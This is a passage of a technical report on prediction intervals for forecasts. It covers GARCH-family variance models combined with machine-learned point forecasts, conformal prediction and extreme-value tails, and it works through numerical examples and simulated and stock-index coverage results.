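Engle (1982), in *Autoregressive Conditional Heteroscedasticity with Estimates of the Variance of United Kingdom Inflation*, introduced the ARCH model, which makes the variance of the next error a weighted sum of recent squared errors:

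σ²ₜ₊₁ = ω + a₁e²ₜ + a₂e²ₜ₋₁ + … + aₖe²ₜ₋ₖ₊₁.

Engle applied ARCH to quarterly British inflation from 1958 to 1977. A regression with constant variance left five errors larger than two standard deviations. That was an acceptable count against the expected 3.5, but all five fell between early 1974 and mid-1976. The ARCH version left three such errors, spread more widely over the period, and its forecast standard deviation ranged from 0.5% to 2.2%. These were in-sample errors from only 77 quarters, so they illustrate clustering but are weak evidence of calibration on new data.

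ARCH models often need many past errors, and therefore many parameters. Bollerslev (1986), in *Generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity*, added past variances to the equation. The most common version, GARCH(1,1), uses one past squared error and one past variance:

σ²ₜ₊₁ = ω + a e²ₜ + b σ²ₜ.

Here ω is a positive constant, and the shock weight a and the persistence b are nonnegative. In a hybrid interval, eₜ is the learned forecaster's latest held-out error, minus any bias. The changing σₜ₊₁ replaces the constant σ̂ of the basic procedure, so the interval runs from ŷ + ē + σₜ₊₁q(α/2) to ŷ + ē + σₜ₊₁q(1 − α/2).

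Suppose ω = 0.05, a = 0.10 and b = 0.85, the current variance is 1, and the latest error is 3. The next variance is

0.05 + 0.10 × 9 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.80.

The standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.34, so the next interval is 34% wider. With normal errors, the 95% half-width goes from 1.96 to 2.63. If the latest error had been zero, the variance would have fallen to 0.90 and the interval would have narrowed by only 5%. The interval therefore widens quickly after a single large error but narrows slowly when errors are small.

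Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly gives

σ²ₜ₊₁ = ω/(1 − b) + a(e²ₜ + b e²ₜ₋₁ + b²e²ₜ₋₂ + …).

With the same parameters, the latest squared error has a weight of 0.10, the one before it has a weight of 0.085, and the weights keep falling by 15% with each step back in time. The model therefore behaves like a very long ARCH model but has only three parameters.

### How quickly the width adapts

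GARCH responds to a change in volatility only after the change has affected the forecast errors. In the two-regime example, the parameters above give an average variance of about 0.5 after a long calm spell. On the first turbulent day, a nominal 95% interval based on that variance covers only about 71% of outcomes, compared with 86% for the constant interval. On average, the variance then closes 15% of the remaining gap to its new level each day. Coverage roughly matches that of the constant interval after four turbulent days and eventually levels off near 93%.

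A larger shock weight would shorten the delay, but the width would also jump after isolated large errors that do not signal a change in volatility.

Some changes in volatility are predictable from the calendar. Bollerslev, Engle and Nelson (1994) note in their survey chapter, *ARCH Models*, that share prices are more volatile around earnings announcements and at the open and close of trading. A GARCH equation that uses only past errors cannot predict these increases, but the analyst can add variables for them.

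Clustered errors may also result from a fault in the forecasting model. Engle suggested that an ARCH effect might reflect an omitted variable or a structural change, in which case finding the cause would be better than modelling the variance. For example, a demand model without a holiday indicator would make large errors over consecutive holidays. GARCH would widen the later intervals, whereas adding the indicator would reduce the errors.

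Engle's test for ARCH effects regresses each squared error on a constant and the k squared errors before it. If the variance is constant, the number of observations times the regression's R² approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom. For British inflation, the test was not significant with one past value, but with four the statistic was 15.2, above the 5% threshold of 9.49. Bollerslev and colleagues warn that the test can also reject when the point forecast misses a nonlinear pattern or a relevant variable, so a rejection does not prove that the errors follow an ARCH process.

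### Forecasting the variance several steps ahead

Given the information available at time t, the expected value of e²ₜ₊₁ is σ²ₜ₊₁. The expected variance one step later is therefore

E[σ²ₜ₊₂] = ω + (a + b)σ²ₜ₊₁.

If a + b is below 1, there is a long-run variance V that this equation leaves unchanged. It satisfies V = ω + (a + b)V, so V = ω/(1 − a − b). Subtracting V from both sides gives

E[σ²ₜ₊₂] − V = (a + b)(σ²ₜ₊₁ − V).

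Each further step multiplies the expected gap by a + b again, so for a horizon of h steps

E[σ²ₜ₊ₕ] = V + (a + b)ʰ⁻¹(σ²ₜ₊₁ − V).

In the example, V = 0.05/0.05 = 1 and a + b = 0.95. After the shock that raised the next variance to 1.80, the expected variance is 1.76 two steps ahead, 1.50 ten steps ahead and 1.30 twenty steps ahead. The gap between the expected variance and V halves about every 13.5 steps. Estimates of a + b from high-frequency financial data are often very close to 1, according to Bollerslev and colleagues. If the sum is exactly 1, there is no finite long-run variance, and a shock affects the forecast variance at every horizon.

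The formula gives the variance of the error for a single period, such as the daily return ten days from now. If daily return errors are uncorrelated, the variance of the error in the total return over ten days is the sum of the ten daily variances. After the shock this sum is 16.4, compared with 10 in normal conditions, so the ten-day interval is 28% wider.

For quantities such as electricity demand, an error in the next hour may carry over into later hours, in which case the variance of ten-hour-ahead errors differs from that of one-hour-ahead errors. One option is to fit GARCH to a separate record of ten-hour-ahead errors. However, the latest error in that record comes from a forecast issued ten hours ago, and successive errors are correlated even if hourly shocks are independent, because the forecast periods overlap.

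The shape of the error distribution also changes with the horizon: even if one-step errors are normal once divided by their standard deviation, errors further ahead have heavier tails because the variance at that time is itself uncertain. Bollerslev and colleagues report a small simulation by Baillie and Bollerslev in which multi-step 95% intervals based on a normal distribution still covered close to 95% of outcomes, but the normal 1% quantile was typically not extreme enough.

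Simulation avoids this assumption. The analyst draws a standardised error, multiplies it by the current standard deviation, updates the variance, and repeats these steps up to the desired horizon. The quantiles of several thousand such paths give the interval.

### Different responses to positive and negative errors

GARCH squares the error, so an error of −3 widens the next interval as much as an error of +3. In share markets, however, volatility tends to rise more after prices fall than after they rise. This is partly because a fall in a company's value makes its debt larger relative to its equity, which makes the shares riskier. Bollerslev and colleagues cite evidence that the effect is too large for debt alone to explain.

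GJR-GARCH, named after Glosten, Jagannathan and Runkle, gives negative errors an extra weight g:

σ²ₜ₊₁ = ω + (a + g·1{eₜ < 0})e²ₜ + b σ²ₜ.

With ω = 0.05, a = 0.05, g = 0.10, b = 0.85 and a current variance of 1, an error of +3 gives a next variance of 1.35 and an error of −3 gives 2.25. The interval widens by 16% after the positive error and by 50% after the negative one. If errors are symmetric, the long-run variance is still 1, because the average weight on the squared error is a + g/2 = 0.10.

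If electricity prices become more volatile after unexpected rises than after unexpected falls, g is negative, which the model allows as long as a + g is at least zero.

Nelson (1991), in *Conditional Heteroskedasticity in Asset Returns*, proposed the exponential GARCH model, or EGARCH, partly to capture this asymmetry. Nelson also objected that GARCH's restrictions on its parameters were often violated by the estimates, and that the persistence of shocks was hard to interpret. EGARCH models the logarithm of the variance. With εₜ = eₜ/σₜ for the standardised error,

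ln σ²ₜ₊₁ = ω + a(|εₜ| − E|εₜ|) + g εₜ + b ln σ²ₜ.

The variance is positive whatever the signs of the parameters, because it is the exponential of the right-hand side. The parameters do not mean the same things as those in GARCH, so their values are not comparable. With ω = 0, a = 0.2, g = −0.1, b = 0.95, normal errors and a current variance of 1, an error of +3 widens the interval by 7% and an error of −3 by 45%.

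The exponential makes EGARCH sensitive to extreme errors. With Student t errors, the expected variance two or more steps ahead is usually infinite, because the exponential of a t variable has no finite mean. Simulation still gives quantiles, but a formula based on the expected variance is useless. The generalised error distribution, which Nelson used, avoids the problem if its tails are lighter than those of the Laplace distribution.

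### Choosing a shape for the standardised errors

A changing variance accounts for some of the heavy tails in a record of errors. Kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised errors, increases with tail weight and is 3 for a normal distribution. In the two-regime example, the errors within each regime are normal, but the pooled errors have a kurtosis of 4.7. GARCH with normal standardised errors has the same effect, and with the parameters above its errors have an overall kurtosis of 3.8.

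This is often not enough for financial prices. In a 1987 paper, Bollerslev therefore combined GARCH with t-distributed errors and illustrated the model on exchange rates and share indices. The analyst uses the t and generalised error distributions as before, but fits them to εₜ instead of eₜ.

Fitting the distribution's shape to the raw errors would count the changing variance twice. In the two-regime example, the standardised errors are normal, but a t distribution with the same kurtosis as the pooled errors has about 7.6 degrees of freedom. Using this t distribution with the correct standard deviation in each regime would make the 99% intervals 14% too wide.

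Maximum likelihood can estimate the variance equation and the shape together. If f is the density of the standardised errors, with mean 0 and variance 1, the log-likelihood is

Σ [ln f(eₜ/σₜ) − ln σₜ].

The first term is low when errors are large relative to the forecast standard deviation. The second lowers the total when the standard deviation is needlessly large.

The analyst can also estimate the shape afterwards, by fitting GARCH as if the errors were normal and then fitting a t distribution to the standardised errors or taking their empirical quantiles. This works because a normal likelihood gives consistent estimates of the variance parameters even for non-normal errors, provided that the equations for the mean and variance are right. *Improved estimation of dynamic models of conditional means and variances* (2024) attributes this result to Bollerslev and Wooldridge. According to Bollerslev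 and colleagues, the two-step approach loses little precision if the true distribution is symmetric but can lose a lot if it is skewed.

Fitting GARCH takes more data than fitting a constant scale. Bollerslev and colleagues put the minimum for reliable statistical tests at about 200 observations, slightly more than the 182-day error windows in Uniejewski's electricity forecasts. In small samples, estimates of a tend to be too high and those of b too low, so the fitted interval widens too much after a shock and narrows too soon.

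### Fitting the forecaster and GARCH separately or together

Two-step fitting trains the forecaster, then fits GARCH to its errors. Joint fitting estimates the parameters of the point forecast and the variance equation together by maximising a single likelihood.

Engle proved that fitting a linear regression by least squares and then fitting the variance equation to its residuals estimates the variance parameters as precisely, in large samples, as fitting both together. The result assumes that the errors are normal and that the variance equation treats positive and negative errors alike. The regression coefficients are less precise in the two-step fit, sometimes by a large factor, because least squares gives observations from volatile periods as much weight as those from calm ones.

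The choice can therefore change the centre of the interval as well as its width. When Engle refitted the inflation model by maximum likelihood, the coefficient on the previous quarter's inflation fell from 0.33 to 0.16, because the new fit gave less weight to the turbulent mid-1970s. Retraining a machine-learning model with each observation weighted by 1/σ²ₜ can provide some of the same benefit.

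Bollerslev and colleagues point out that the separation result typically fails for EGARCH and other asymmetric variance equations. It also fails when the point forecast depends on the variance, for example if investors expect higher returns in riskier periods. Such models generally have to be fitted jointly even to get consistent estimates.

These results assume a correctly specified model with a fixed number of parameters, an assumption that rarely suits neural networks or boosted trees. For such flexible forecasters, joint fitting has a serious weakness because it estimates the variance from in-sample errors. A network that can fit its training data perfectly can raise the likelihood without limit by shrinking the errors and ω towards zero together. Early stopping and other restrictions on the network reduce this problem, but two-step fitting to held-out errors avoids it. Avoiding it usually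 matters more for flexible forecasters than the precision lost by fitting in two steps.

### Three designs called hybrid

Researchers use the word "hybrid" for at least three combinations of machine learning and GARCH.

| Design | Centre | Scale | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mean with GARCH errors | Machine-learned point forecast | GARCH equation fitted to forecast errors | Normal, t or generalised error distribution |
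| GARCH parameters fed into a network | Often a simple average of past values | Output of the network | Often missing, because volatility is the quantity being forecast |
| Learned variance model | Any point forecast | Machine-learned function of past squared errors | Parametric or conformal |

Only a learned mean with GARCH errors meets this report's definition of a hybrid interval. Moudiki's *Any-mean-model + GARCH(1, 1) for probabilistic stock forecasting* provides working R code for this design. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (Cho and Matteson, 2026) adapts it to models that predict a spread as well as a point value, dividing each error by the predicted spread before fitting GARCH.

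*Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (2025) also uses GARCH to scale the interval, but does not assume a parametric shape for the errors. It fits an AR(1)-GARCH(1,1) model to the errors of an averaged forecast. The AR(1) part predicts each error from the previous one. The method subtracts this prediction from the error, divides the remainder by the GARCH standard deviation, and builds a conformal interval from the results. If errors of the same sign tend to follow one another, the AR(1) part moves the centre of the interval, which a variance equation alone cannot do.

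Kim and Won (2018), in *Forecasting the volatility of stock price index*, instead fed the estimated parameters of several GARCH-type models, along with other variables, into a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries information forward through a sequence. The network produced a point forecast of the volatility of a Korean share index. An interval for the return also requires a centre and a distribution shape.

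According to *Prediction Inference for Hybrid Models on Realized Volatility Forecasting* (Parrella and Wu, 2026), papers on this design mostly report the accuracy of the volatility forecast rather than interval coverage. For example, *The Performance and Error Analysis of LSTM Model Combined with Various GARCH Models in Stock Forecasting* compares networks on the same Korean market using four measures of point error.

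Such measures reveal little about calibration. If one model always forecasts a standard deviation 20% too high and another always 20% too low, their mean absolute errors are equal. But if returns are normally distributed, the first model's nominal 95% intervals cover 98% of outcomes and the second's cover 88%.

Parrella and Wu construct intervals for realised volatility (the standard deviation of returns over the next few days or weeks) rather than for the returns themselves. In one version of their model, an LSTM learns to predict √(π/2)·|eₜ|, where eₜ is the return minus a recent average. If the errors are normal, the expected value of this target is their standard deviation, σₜ. If they follow a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, it is 8% lower, so the network would underestimate the standard deviation even with unlimited data. In another version, the network is trained jointly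 with an ARMA model of the mean, using a normal likelihood.

A learned variance model replaces the GARCH equation with a regression of squared errors on their past values. This regression can learn patterns that GARCH excludes, such as a variance that rises only after two large errors in a row. Techtonique's *Beyond GARCH* has R code that fits the variance model with ridge regression, random forests and other methods, then applies conformal prediction to the standardised errors.

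Squared errors are a very noisy guide to the variance, however. In the GARCH example with normal errors, even a perfect variance forecast would explain only about 9% of the variation in squared errors, so a flexible method can easily overfit the noise. Consistent with this concern, Bollerslev and colleagues describe an early study of US share returns by Pagan and Schwert, in which nonparametric variance models could outperform GARCH and EGARCH in-sample, but their performance deteriorated out of sample.

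## What theory and simulation say about coverage

A hybrid interval contains the outcome with the stated probability, in calm and turbulent periods alike, if four conditions hold:

- The centre is unbiased. After any correction, it equals the expected outcome given the information available at the time.
- The scale is the standard deviation of the error at that time, not its long-run average.
- The fitted shape matches the distribution of the standardised errors.
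- The errors made in estimating the centre, scale and shape are small enough to ignore.

No real forecast meets all four exactly, so it helps to know how much coverage each failure costs.

### The cost of each failure

Suppose the errors are normal. If the fitted scale is 10% too small, a nominal 95% interval extends 0.9 × 1.96 = 1.76 true standard deviations either side of the forecast and covers 92.2% of outcomes. With the correct scale, a bias of half a standard deviation lowers coverage by about the same amount. The other figures below come from the same calculation.

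| Failure | Coverage at nominal 95% | Coverage at nominal 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Centre off by half a standard deviation | 92.1% | 98.0% |
| Scale 10% too small | 92.2% | 98.0% |
| Both of these together | 88.5% | 96.3% |
| Normal shape when errors follow a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom | 94.7% | 97.9% |
| Estimation error in the centre ignored, with a tenth of the noise variance | 93.8% | 98.6% |

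Small biases reduce coverage only slightly, because the loss grows with the square of the bias. Halving the bias from half a standard deviation to a quarter cuts the shortfall in a 95% interval's coverage from 2.9 percentage points to 0.7. Halving the scale error from 10% to 5% cuts the shortfall only from 2.8 points to 1.3. Once the obvious bias is gone, improving the scale is therefore usually more important than further correcting the centre.

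A noisy estimate of the scale lowers average coverage even if the estimate is right on average. If the scale is 30% too small half the time and 30% too large the other half, a nominal 95% interval covers 83.0% of outcomes in the first case and 98.9% in the second, an average of 91.0%. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) explain in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* that outcomes become rarer further into the tail, so moving a limit inwards loses more coverage than moving it outwards by the same amount gains.

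### Recovering the variance with the wrong distribution

Gaussian quasi-maximum likelihood, which fits GARCH as if the errors were normal, can give the right variance even when they are not. To see why, note that, apart from constants, an error e contributes

−½ [ln s² + e²/s²]

to the normal log-likelihood, where s² is the variance that the analyst is trying out. If the true variance is σ² and the errors have mean zero, the average of e² is σ², so the average contribution is

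−½ [ln s² + σ²/s²].

This expression is largest at s² = σ² whatever the shape of the distribution, because only the average squared error enters the formula.

Other likelihoods lack this property. A Laplace likelihood estimates the standard deviation as √2 times the mean absolute error. For normal errors the mean absolute error is 0.80σ, so the estimate is 1.13σ, or 13% too high. *Non-Gaussian Quasi Maximum Likelihood Estimation of GARCH Models* (Qi, Xiu and Fan, 2010) shows that likelihoods based on the Student t or generalised error distribution generally have the same problem unless the true distribution belongs to the chosen family. Estimating the shape parameter as well does not remove the bias.

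In large samples, this bias multiplies every volatility forecast by the same constant. It cancels if the analyst divides the errors by the estimated volatility and takes quantiles of the results, because the standardised errors are too small by the same factor. With quantiles from the fitted family instead, the bias remains, and the nominal 95% interval in the Laplace example would cover 98.3% of outcomes.

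Estimates from a normal likelihood are less precise when the errors have heavy tails. The usual large-sample theory also requires a finite fourth moment, which a t distribution with four or fewer degrees of freedom does not have. Qi and colleagues propose fitting the model with a normal likelihood first, using the standardised errors to estimate the constant, and then refitting with a heavy-tailed likelihood that uses this estimate as a correction.

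All these results assume that the errors have mean zero given the past, which a learned forecaster does not guarantee. If the forecast differs from the true expected outcome by d, the average squared error is σ² + d². Maximizing the normal likelihood then fits the variance to this sum, and a GARCH equation can track the sum only if d² moves with past errors.

For example, suppose a demand model predicts the expected outcome exactly on nine days in ten but misses it by two standard deviations of the noise on the tenth. A constant scale fitted to all the errors is 18% larger than the standard deviation of the noise. This extra width keeps the overall coverage of the nominal 95% interval at 94.4%, but coverage on the bad days is only 63%. GARCH would widen the interval after a bad day, when the extra width may no longer be needed.

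### Why ignoring estimation error causes undercoverage

Even a forecaster with the right form has to estimate its parameters from limited data. If f(x) is the true expected outcome for inputs x and f̂(x) is the learned forecast, the forecast error has two parts:

y − f̂(x) = ε + [f(x) − f̂(x)].

The first part, ε, is noise that no forecaster could predict, and the second is estimation error. The statistician Dimitris Politis argued in 2015 that standard intervals cover too little because they allow only for ε. Parrella and Wu restate the argument for linear regression, where the typical estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows. The standard interval is therefore valid in the limit, but estimation error can matter a great deal in a small sample.

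With 10 coefficients and 100 observations, estimation error adds about 10% to the variance of the forecast error. An interval that uses the exact quantiles of ε then covers 93.8% of outcomes instead of 95%. Taking the scale from in-sample errors, which are too small, lowers coverage to 92.4%. With 1,000 observations, the interval scaled from in-sample errors covers 94.8%.

Held-out errors include both noise in the outcome and the forecaster's estimation error, so a distribution fitted to them accounts for the average estimation error. But estimation error is usually largest for inputs unlike the training data, and a single error distribution treats these inputs the same as ordinary ones.

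Politis's remedy is the "pertinent" prediction interval, which uses simulation to measure the estimation error. *Prediction Inference of Time Series with Standard ReLU Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, 2026) applies it to a neural network that predicts the next value from recent ones. The analyst trains the network, collects its errors, and generates an artificial series by feeding the network's own forecasts back into it with randomly drawn errors added. The analyst then trains a second network on this series, makes a forecast with it, and records the difference between a simulated future value and that forecast. Repeating this up to 1,000 times gives a distribution of differences that includes both noise and estimation error, and the analyst adds its quantiles to the original forecast to form the interval. According to *Deep Limit Model-free Prediction in Regression* (2024), this distribution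 takes less data to approximate than the conditional distribution of the outcome does directly.

Wu compared the network with kernel regression, which averages past outcomes with similar inputs. In the hardest simulation, each value depended on the sum of the previous ten, and the training series had 500 observations. Over 1,000 replications, the pertinent one-step interval covered 95.5% of outcomes with the network but only 89.8%, below the nominal level, with kernel regression. With ten inputs, few past cases are similar enough to average, so the kernel forecasts were poor, and simulating the estimation error did not compensate for this.

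The theory behind these intervals has gaps that matter for machine learning. Wu assumes that the network's estimation error converges to a fixed distribution as the sample grows, which nobody has proved for networks trained on time series. The analysis covers only networks with fewer parameters than observations. It also requires independent, identically distributed noise, so it does not apply to errors with GARCH variance.

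Even when average coverage is correct, the interval computed from one particular dataset can cover future outcomes less often than the nominal level. Zhang and Politis (2020), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals with asymptotic conditional validity and unconditional guarantees*, studied this problem for linear-model intervals built by resampling the model's errors. In large samples, the chance of such undercoverage is about 50%. Reducing that chance requires a wider interval, and Zhang and Politis give an algorithm that widens it by a controlled amount.

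### What conformal prediction can guarantee

The conformal guarantee requires exchangeable errors, but the fitted error distribution can have the wrong shape and the point forecasts can be biased. The guaranteed coverage is an average over possible held-out records as well as outcomes. Pasche and colleagues give the distribution of coverage for one fixed record of independent errors. With 199 errors and a 90% target, it is a beta distribution with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points, so about one record in six gives an interval that covers less than 88% of outcomes.

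Time series can break exchangeability through dependence between observations or through a change in their distribution. Dependence alone does limited damage. Stocker and colleagues show that coverage is at least

1 − α − (ε_cal + δ_cal + ε_train).

The first two terms in the bracket measure how poorly the held-out errors may represent the true error distribution, and the third measures how strongly the new outcome depends on the training data. All three are small for a long, stable series in which the influence of the past fades quickly. The bound guarantees little about coverage when the distribution changes, for example when a website's traffic triples overnight and every later forecast is too low.

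Adaptive conformal inference responds to such changes by adjusting the nominal miss rate after each outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a 10% target and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the next miss rate from 10% to 9.1%, which widens the interval, and a hit raises it to 10.1%. The long-run miss rate approaches the target whatever the series does. In Stocker and colleagues' simulation of a sudden jump in the mean, this method kept coverage close to 90%, unlike ordinary split conformal prediction. But the guarantee is still only about an average.

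Without assumptions about the data, no method can give a useful coverage guarantee for each individual forecast. Suppose a model forecasts demand using tomorrow's temperature, measured exactly. That exact temperature has never occurred before, so past data cannot rule out that demand behaves differently there. A theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that when the inputs vary continuously, a method that guarantees 95% coverage at every temperature, under every possible distribution, must include any given demand value, however implausible, with a probability of at least 95%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) state in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that the resulting intervals have infinite expected length.

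Weakening the requirement does not help much. Barber and colleagues considered methods that guarantee 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of cases. A simple way to achieve this is to use an interval with 99.5% average coverage. It misses 0.5% of all cases, so even if every miss falls in the same tenth, it misses only 5% of that group. For normal errors, this interval is 43% wider than a 95% interval. Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can do substantially better than this kind of solution.

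Coverage guarantees become practical if the analyst specifies in advance which cases belong together. Barber and colleagues adapted split conformal prediction to guarantee coverage within each group in a restricted set, such as patients with similar characteristics. A GARCH equation also groups cases, but by assumption, because it treats days with the same forecast volatility as alike.

### Conformal quantiles of scaled errors

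The two approaches combine easily. The analyst divides each held-out error by the standard deviation forecast for that date, which gives the score

rᵢ = |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|/σ̂ᵢ.

The new interval is ŷ ± qσ̂, where q is the conformal quantile of these scores and replaces the quantile of a fitted shape. q sets the overall width of the interval, which still widens when the parametric model gives a larger σ̂.

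If the scale model is right up to a constant factor and the shape of the error distribution does not change, the scaled errors are exchangeable even though the raw errors are not, and coverage is correct at every level of volatility. If the scale model is wrong, ranking the scaled errors can at best make coverage correct on average.

In the earlier example, the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 half the time and 1.32 the other half. If the scale model reacts too weakly and forecasts 0.6 and 1.25, the 95% quantile of the scaled errors is q = 1.88. Average coverage is then exactly 95%, but it is 97.6% in the calm half and 92.4% in the turbulent half. A constant-width interval with the same average coverage would cover only 90% in the turbulent half, so this imperfect scale model removes about half of the shortfall there. Pasche and colleagues caution that intervals from scaled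 errors tend to adapt too little in practice.

### Very high coverage levels

At very high coverage levels, conformal intervals are infinite unless there are enough held-out errors, and a fitted t distribution relies on errors from the middle of the distribution to determine its tail. Pasche and colleagues use a parametric distribution for the tail alone. They take the scores above a high threshold u and fit a generalised Pareto distribution, the form that the tails of most common distributions approach. If 5% of scores exceed u, the estimated quantile for a miss rate α is

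u + (s/ξ)[(0.05/α)^ξ − 1],

where s is the scale of the excesses over u, and ξ is larger for heavier tails.

The estimate of ξ is very uncertain in small samples. For example, if 50 of 1,000 scores exceed a threshold of 3, with s = 1 and ξ = 0.25, the limit for a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 is 17.9. The standard error of ξ is then about 0.18, and changing ξ by that amount while keeping s fixed moves the limit down to 10.9 or up to 33.9. Pasche and colleagues therefore use the upper end of a confidence interval for the quantile instead of the point estimate. They split the target miss rate α roughly in half between the chance that the confidence interval is wrong and the chance that an outcome exceeds the true quantile.

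The test used simulated data with ten inputs, two of which affected the spread. The noise followed a t distribution whose degrees of freedom ranged from about 3 to 10 depending on one input. The simulation had 100 repetitions for each combination of the number of calibration scores (1,000, 3,163 or 10,000) and the miss rate (from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000). The intervals were one-sided because only the upper limit matters for risks such as floods.

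Ordinary conformal intervals were infinite in most of these settings. The plain generalised Pareto estimate covered too little with small calibration samples and at the highest coverage levels. The most cautious type of confidence interval, based on the profile likelihood, reached the target coverage on average in every setting when the underlying quantile forecast was exact. When the forecast came from a neural network, this interval fell slightly short only at a miss rate of 1 in 100,000 with the largest sample. Without correction, the neural network's quantile forecasts covered too little.

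Because the method is cautious, its intervals covered more than necessary at the less extreme levels, and at all levels when the noise was normal. The profile-likelihood calculation also ran into numerical problems in up to 85% of repetitions with 1,000 scores, though never with 10,000. The method has no finite-sample guarantee, since it depends on the tail already having its limiting form above the threshold.

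Pasche and colleagues also forecast the flow of the river Aare in Bern, using ten years of daily data for calibration and 38 for testing. Their intervals met the target at every level above 95%. At the highest level, 99.99%, only 1.4 exceedances were expected in the whole test period. Even if the true miss rate had been twice the stated rate, the chance of at most one exceedance would have been about 23%, assuming independent days. Several decades of data are therefore barely enough to test a forecast at this level, which is why simulation is useful here.

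### Volatility hybrids in simulated markets

Parrella and Wu directly compare GARCH with combinations of GARCH and a neural network. The network forecasts volatility, not the mean, and the intervals are for realised volatility over the next 5 or 20 trading days, so the study is only indirect evidence about a learned point forecast with GARCH errors. However, they do test several of the conditions above, including the shape of the errors and the effect of estimation.

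In both simulated processes, the return depends on the previous day's return and error, the variance follows a GARCH model, and the noise is t-distributed with 5 degrees of freedom. The first process has constant parameters, with a shock weight of 0.10 and a persistence of 0.73. In the second, the shock weight falls from 0.10 to 0.05 during the sample while the persistence rises from 0.55 to 0.80. For each process, Parrella and Wu simulated 500 series of 250 observations and another 500 series of 500 observations. At the end of each series, they made one forecast for each horizon, using 2,000 simulated future paths to compute each 95% interval.

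One hybrid uses an ARMA model for the mean return, and the other uses an average of the last few returns. Each has a basic version with normal errors and an "empirical" version that draws from the model's standardised errors, which keeps their heavy tails. A "conformal extension" then measures how far earlier realised volatilities fell outside the model's intervals, as a fraction of interval width, and extends both ends by the 95% quantile of these fractions.

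This extension lacks the usual conformal guarantee. The past periods overlap, so the scores are dependent. The network had also already trained on those periods, so its errors on them are likely to be too small. With 250 observations, only 46 scores are available at the 5-day horizon and 31 at the 20-day horizon.

| Process, observations, horizon | GARCH, normal | ARMA hybrid, normal | ARMA hybrid, empirical | ARMA hybrid, empirical and extended | Mean hybrid, empirical and extended |
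|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 250, 5 days | 90.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% | 93.0% | 90.6% |
| First, 500, 5 days | 90.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| First, 250, 20 days | 88.0% | 80.2% | 86.0% | 88.2% | 85.6% |
| First, 500, 20 days | 90.6% | 86.4% | 91.0% | 92.8% | 90.6% |
| Second, 250, 5 days | 93.4% | 88.4% | 90.4% | 92.4% | 95.4% |
| Second, 500, 5 days | 93.6% | 86.4% | 89.0% | 90.8% | 95.0% |
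| Second, 250, 20 days | 89.4% | 79.2% | 84.4% | 85.8% | 91.2% |
| Second, 500, 20 days | 92.2% | 80.4% | 86.4% | 88.0% | 94.2% |

With 500 replications, a coverage rate near 90% has a standard error of 1.3 points. A gap of 2 points is a difference of ten series, so smaller gaps may be noise. The gap between GARCH and the basic ARMA hybrid in the first row is borderline, but the gaps of 8 to 12 points in three of the 20-day rows are much larger than sampling error.

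The ARMA hybrid had a lower root-mean-square error than GARCH in five of the eight settings, but with normal draws its intervals had lower coverage in seven of the eight. Its intervals were much narrower. In the second process, with 250 observations and a 20-day horizon, they were a third narrower than GARCH's and covered 79.2% of outcomes, compared with 89.4% for GARCH. A likely cause is that the simulated paths ignore estimation error. They treat the fitted model as the true one, although its network has more than 4,000 weights and was trained on 250 or 500 observations. Parrella and Wu attribute the remaining undercoverage partly to this omission.

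Replacing normal draws with empirical ones raised the ARMA hybrid's coverage by 2 to 6 points, and the conformal extension added another 1.4 to 2.4. With both changes, the hybrid's coverage was at least as high as GARCH's in all four settings of the first process, with narrower intervals. In the second process, its coverage was still lower than GARCH's in all four settings. The comparison gives the hybrid an advantage because GARCH received neither improvement. Empirical draws work just as well with a plain GARCH model and would probably have raised its coverage too.

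The mean hybrid's coverage was often the closest to 95%, partly because its centre was inaccurate. Returns in these processes are correlated from day to day, and an average of recent returns captures this poorly. Even with unlimited data, errors around a five-day average would have a standard deviation 37% larger than that of the true noise. This inaccuracy widens the intervals, which offsets some of the estimation error they leave out. The two effects may not balance in another series.

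### From simulated to real returns

A simulation can measure how much a known fault harms coverage, but not how common that fault is in real data. Both simulated processes have GARCH variance, which favours GARCH and every model that takes GARCH estimates as inputs. Neither includes unexpected market crashes, skewed errors or lasting changes in average volatility. Coverage over 500 separate series also does not measure local coverage, because it mixes forecasts made in calm conditions with those made in turbulent ones.

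Parrella and Wu also tested the models on real returns from four broad US share indices, including the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones. The data run from January 2020 to December 2025, so they include the March 2020 crash. They refitted the models on rolling windows of 250 or 500 days, which gave 1,238 or 988 forecasts per index. Two window lengths, two horizons and four indices make 16 scenarios. Widths and root-mean-square errors below are relative to GARCH.

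| Model | Average coverage | Lowest coverage in any scenario | Width | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH, normal | 88.5% | 79.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| EGARCH, normal | 85.3% | 76.7% | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Network without GARCH inputs, normal | 85.6% | 78.2% | 1.78 | 1.39 |
| ARMA hybrid, normal | 85.6% | 75.4% | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| ARMA hybrid, empirical and extended | 88.6% | 78.7% | 0.97 | 0.95 |
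| Mean hybrid, normal | 91.1% | 87.6% | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| Mean hybrid, empirical and extended | 92.5% | 89.8% | 1.44 | 1.11 |

Every model's average coverage was below 95%, and GARCH's was 88.5%, down from about 91% across the eight simulated settings. Small differences between models mean little because the 16 scenarios are far from independent. Their forecast periods overlap, and all four indices had their largest one-day fall on the same date.

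The most accurate point forecasts again had intervals with low coverage. The mean hybrid had the best coverage, but its intervals were up to 44% wider than GARCH's and its point forecasts were 11% less accurate. Parrella and Wu do not report interval scores, so it is unclear whether the extra coverage justified the extra width. The ARMA hybrid with both improvements roughly matched GARCH in coverage and width. The basic ARMA hybrid was almost indistinguishable from EGARCH, which has no neural network and few parameters.

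## The same point forecast with different error distributions

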